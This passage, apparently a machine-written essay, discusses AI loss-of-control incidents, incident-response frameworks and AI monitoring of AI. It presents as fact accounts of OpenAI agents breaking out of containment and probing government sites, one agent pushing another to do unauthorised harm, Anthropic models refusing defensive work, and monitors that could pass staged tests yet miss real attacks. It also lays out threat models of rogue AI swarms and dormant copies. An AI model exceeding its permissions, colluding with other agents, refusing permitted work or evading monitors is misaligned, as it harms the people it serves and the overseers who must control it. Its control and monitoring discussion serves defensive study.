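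An AI system's dependence on people also protects them only until it can replace or coerce them. To run power stations and data centres without people, it would need robots that could do a great deal of physical work, including constant maintenance. Until then, it might get people's help by paying or deceiving them, as Cortés got help from allies who did not expect Spanish rule.

### Changing the rules

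After July, OpenAI changed its own rules within weeks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document why a large training run is safe before they continue it. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as is done in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft.

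*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing unexpected failures. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A self-correcting contest should work this way, with each failure making the next one less likely.

Companies keep voluntary rules only as long as they can bear the competitive disadvantage. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the August monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A rival that skips it could use that computing power to build a better model. Rules that bind every company would solve this, but governments have been slower to act. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed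 US government sites*, reports that President Trump agreed with China's President Xi to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

The British refund rules worked because they made the firms that could prevent the fraud pay for it. An AI company whose model breaks into another firm may face lawsuits and investigations, but no law yet requires it to pay a fixed amount for the damage. Such a law might well make companies stop suspicious test runs sooner. It would do little about a disaster so large that the company would no longer exist to pay, nor perhaps the courts to make it pay, so rules for the worst cases have to prevent the loss.

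### Planning for after control is lost

Most work on AI safety tries to prevent a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* asks what people should do after one, and sorts the possibilities by how deeply the AI has become embedded in computers, power and other infrastructure:

| | Slightly embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI with limited ability | Nuisance rogue: may resist shutdown but is not hard to contain | Swarm: many modest agents that copy themselves across data centres and home devices |
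| Hostile AI with great ability | Escape window: newly independent but still reliant on computers that people can identify | Rogue AI: prepared for attempts to contain it, perhaps with money or property |
| Accidental and slow | Weakened oversight: an easy way back remains | Slow capture: years of growing dependence and fading human skills |
| Accidental and fast | Cascade: failures spread between AI systems, as in a stock market flash crash | Runaway interaction: AI systems in several industries reinforce one another's behaviour |

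The framework plans a response to all eight, so it treats them all as recoverable, although the worst involve enormous losses and are close to unrecoverable. It doesn't list the unrecoverable cases, but recommends that experts identify them and then find protections, such as the hand-operated power controls, that would make recovery possible.

For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Against a hostile system, people should escalate step by step and keep every restriction in place until they confirm that the threat is gone. A contained system might have left dormant copies on ordinary devices, and these could restart once people relax. The surest remedy would be to replace the affected computers and networks, much as Maersk rebuilt its systems from clean software without waiting to understand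 everything NotPetya had done.

The July incident has features of both sides of this division. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to escape human control, but they worked around each new obstacle as an adversary would. In early July OpenAI responded as if to an accident, with a repair and a quick restart, and the agents got out again within about a day. Defenders who aren't sure which kind of problem they have should probably assume it is the hostile kind, at least when keeping a system switched off does little harm.

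That advice is much harder to follow when the restrictions do great harm. The framework's most drastic step is to shut down power and production, which could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. By the bank's rule, if a shutdown would do as much harm as the AI system, it makes sense only when the threat is more likely than not to be real. A clever system could try to keep the evidence below that level. If stocks of food and emergency power cut the harm from a shutdown to a ninth of what it would otherwise be, a 10% chance of a real threat would be enough to justify it. Preparing for a shutdown therefore makes it more believable that people would carry one out, and the framework suggests that this might deter an AI system from trying to take over.

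The framework's optimism looks least secure for slow capture. Circuit breakers react to sudden changes, so a dependence that grows over twenty years may never trip one. The framework's account of accidental loss also includes cases where people can't agree to switch the systems off. A plan that relies on governments to order a shutdown offers little help if they have lost the will or the power to do so.

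### When AI runs the defence

Older security contests are least useful as a guide to cases where the attacker can disable the defence. Spammers and fraudsters need working mail servers and banks, and they can rarely disable anyone's defences. A rootkit comes closer to doing so, but its victims can still turn to clean machines and to people the malware can't influence. With AI, the attacker and the defence may run on the same kind of model, sometimes in the same building.

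AI systems already do some of the work of overseeing other AI systems. In OpenAI's monitoring system, classifiers monitor a model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can call in staff. The company's strongest models also continually test its containment for gaps. People still make the important decisions, but they increasingly rely on AI systems for the information behind them.

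One reason for hope is that defenders will have AI too, and theirs will have some advantages. A developer can give its monitors more computing power than a misbehaving agent has, let them read the agent's reasoning, and rehearse thousands of attacks in private, while the agent may get only one attempt. Defensive AI has already helped in practice. Hugging Face used it to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events, and OpenAI's monitors caught the September incident within minutes. If both sides improve at the same rate and nothing else changes, the advantage could keep swinging between them, as it has with malware.

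All of this assumes that the defending AI does its job, and the July incident gives reasons to check that assumption. Anthropic's models refused much of the defensive work. That is the safer way to fail, but a hospital under attack would still have lost time it needed. The OpenAI agents also took on goals from one another too easily. One agent held back because it recognised that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm, and another then told it to go ahead, giving it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents can be manipulated. A monitor that reads a hostile agent's messages all day could be vulnerable to the same pressure.

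A monitor may also share the faults of the model it watches. Mowshowitz notes that at least one of the models that attacked OpenAI's network on 19 July belonged to the company's then unreleased Astra class, although it was not the version meant for the public. If developers used another Astra model as the monitor, it may have the same fault that led to the attack. An older or differently trained model is less likely to have that fault, but it may be too weak to understand what a more capable agent is doing.

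Developers can test a monitor by staging attacks. If it reports 300 out of 300, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1%, provided it treats real attacks like staged ones. A monitor that can tell the difference might pass every test and still fail to report real attacks. METR has therefore asked for evidence that doesn't depend on how a model behaves in tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants outside investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents, and to retrain models without parts of that data to see what caused the behaviour.

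For the most dangerous cases, Vermeer, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, has proposed an AI that finds and removes rogue AIs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that such an AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as the ones it targets. If it worked, people would then have to regain control of that AI.

Defenders can get much of the benefit of AI without trusting it that far. A monitor that can only raise an alarm does less harm if it turns out to be untrustworthy than one that can also cancel alarms or change the controls. The switch that stops a model can be simple software that people can check line by line, and it can stop the model by default when it loses contact with the monitor. This design still fails if the monitor doesn't raise an alarm when it should, so it needs several unrelated monitors and some people who look at the raw records themselves.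 It is uncertain how long people can usefully do that. Even in July, Hugging Face needed an AI model to help it read the records of a five-day attack.
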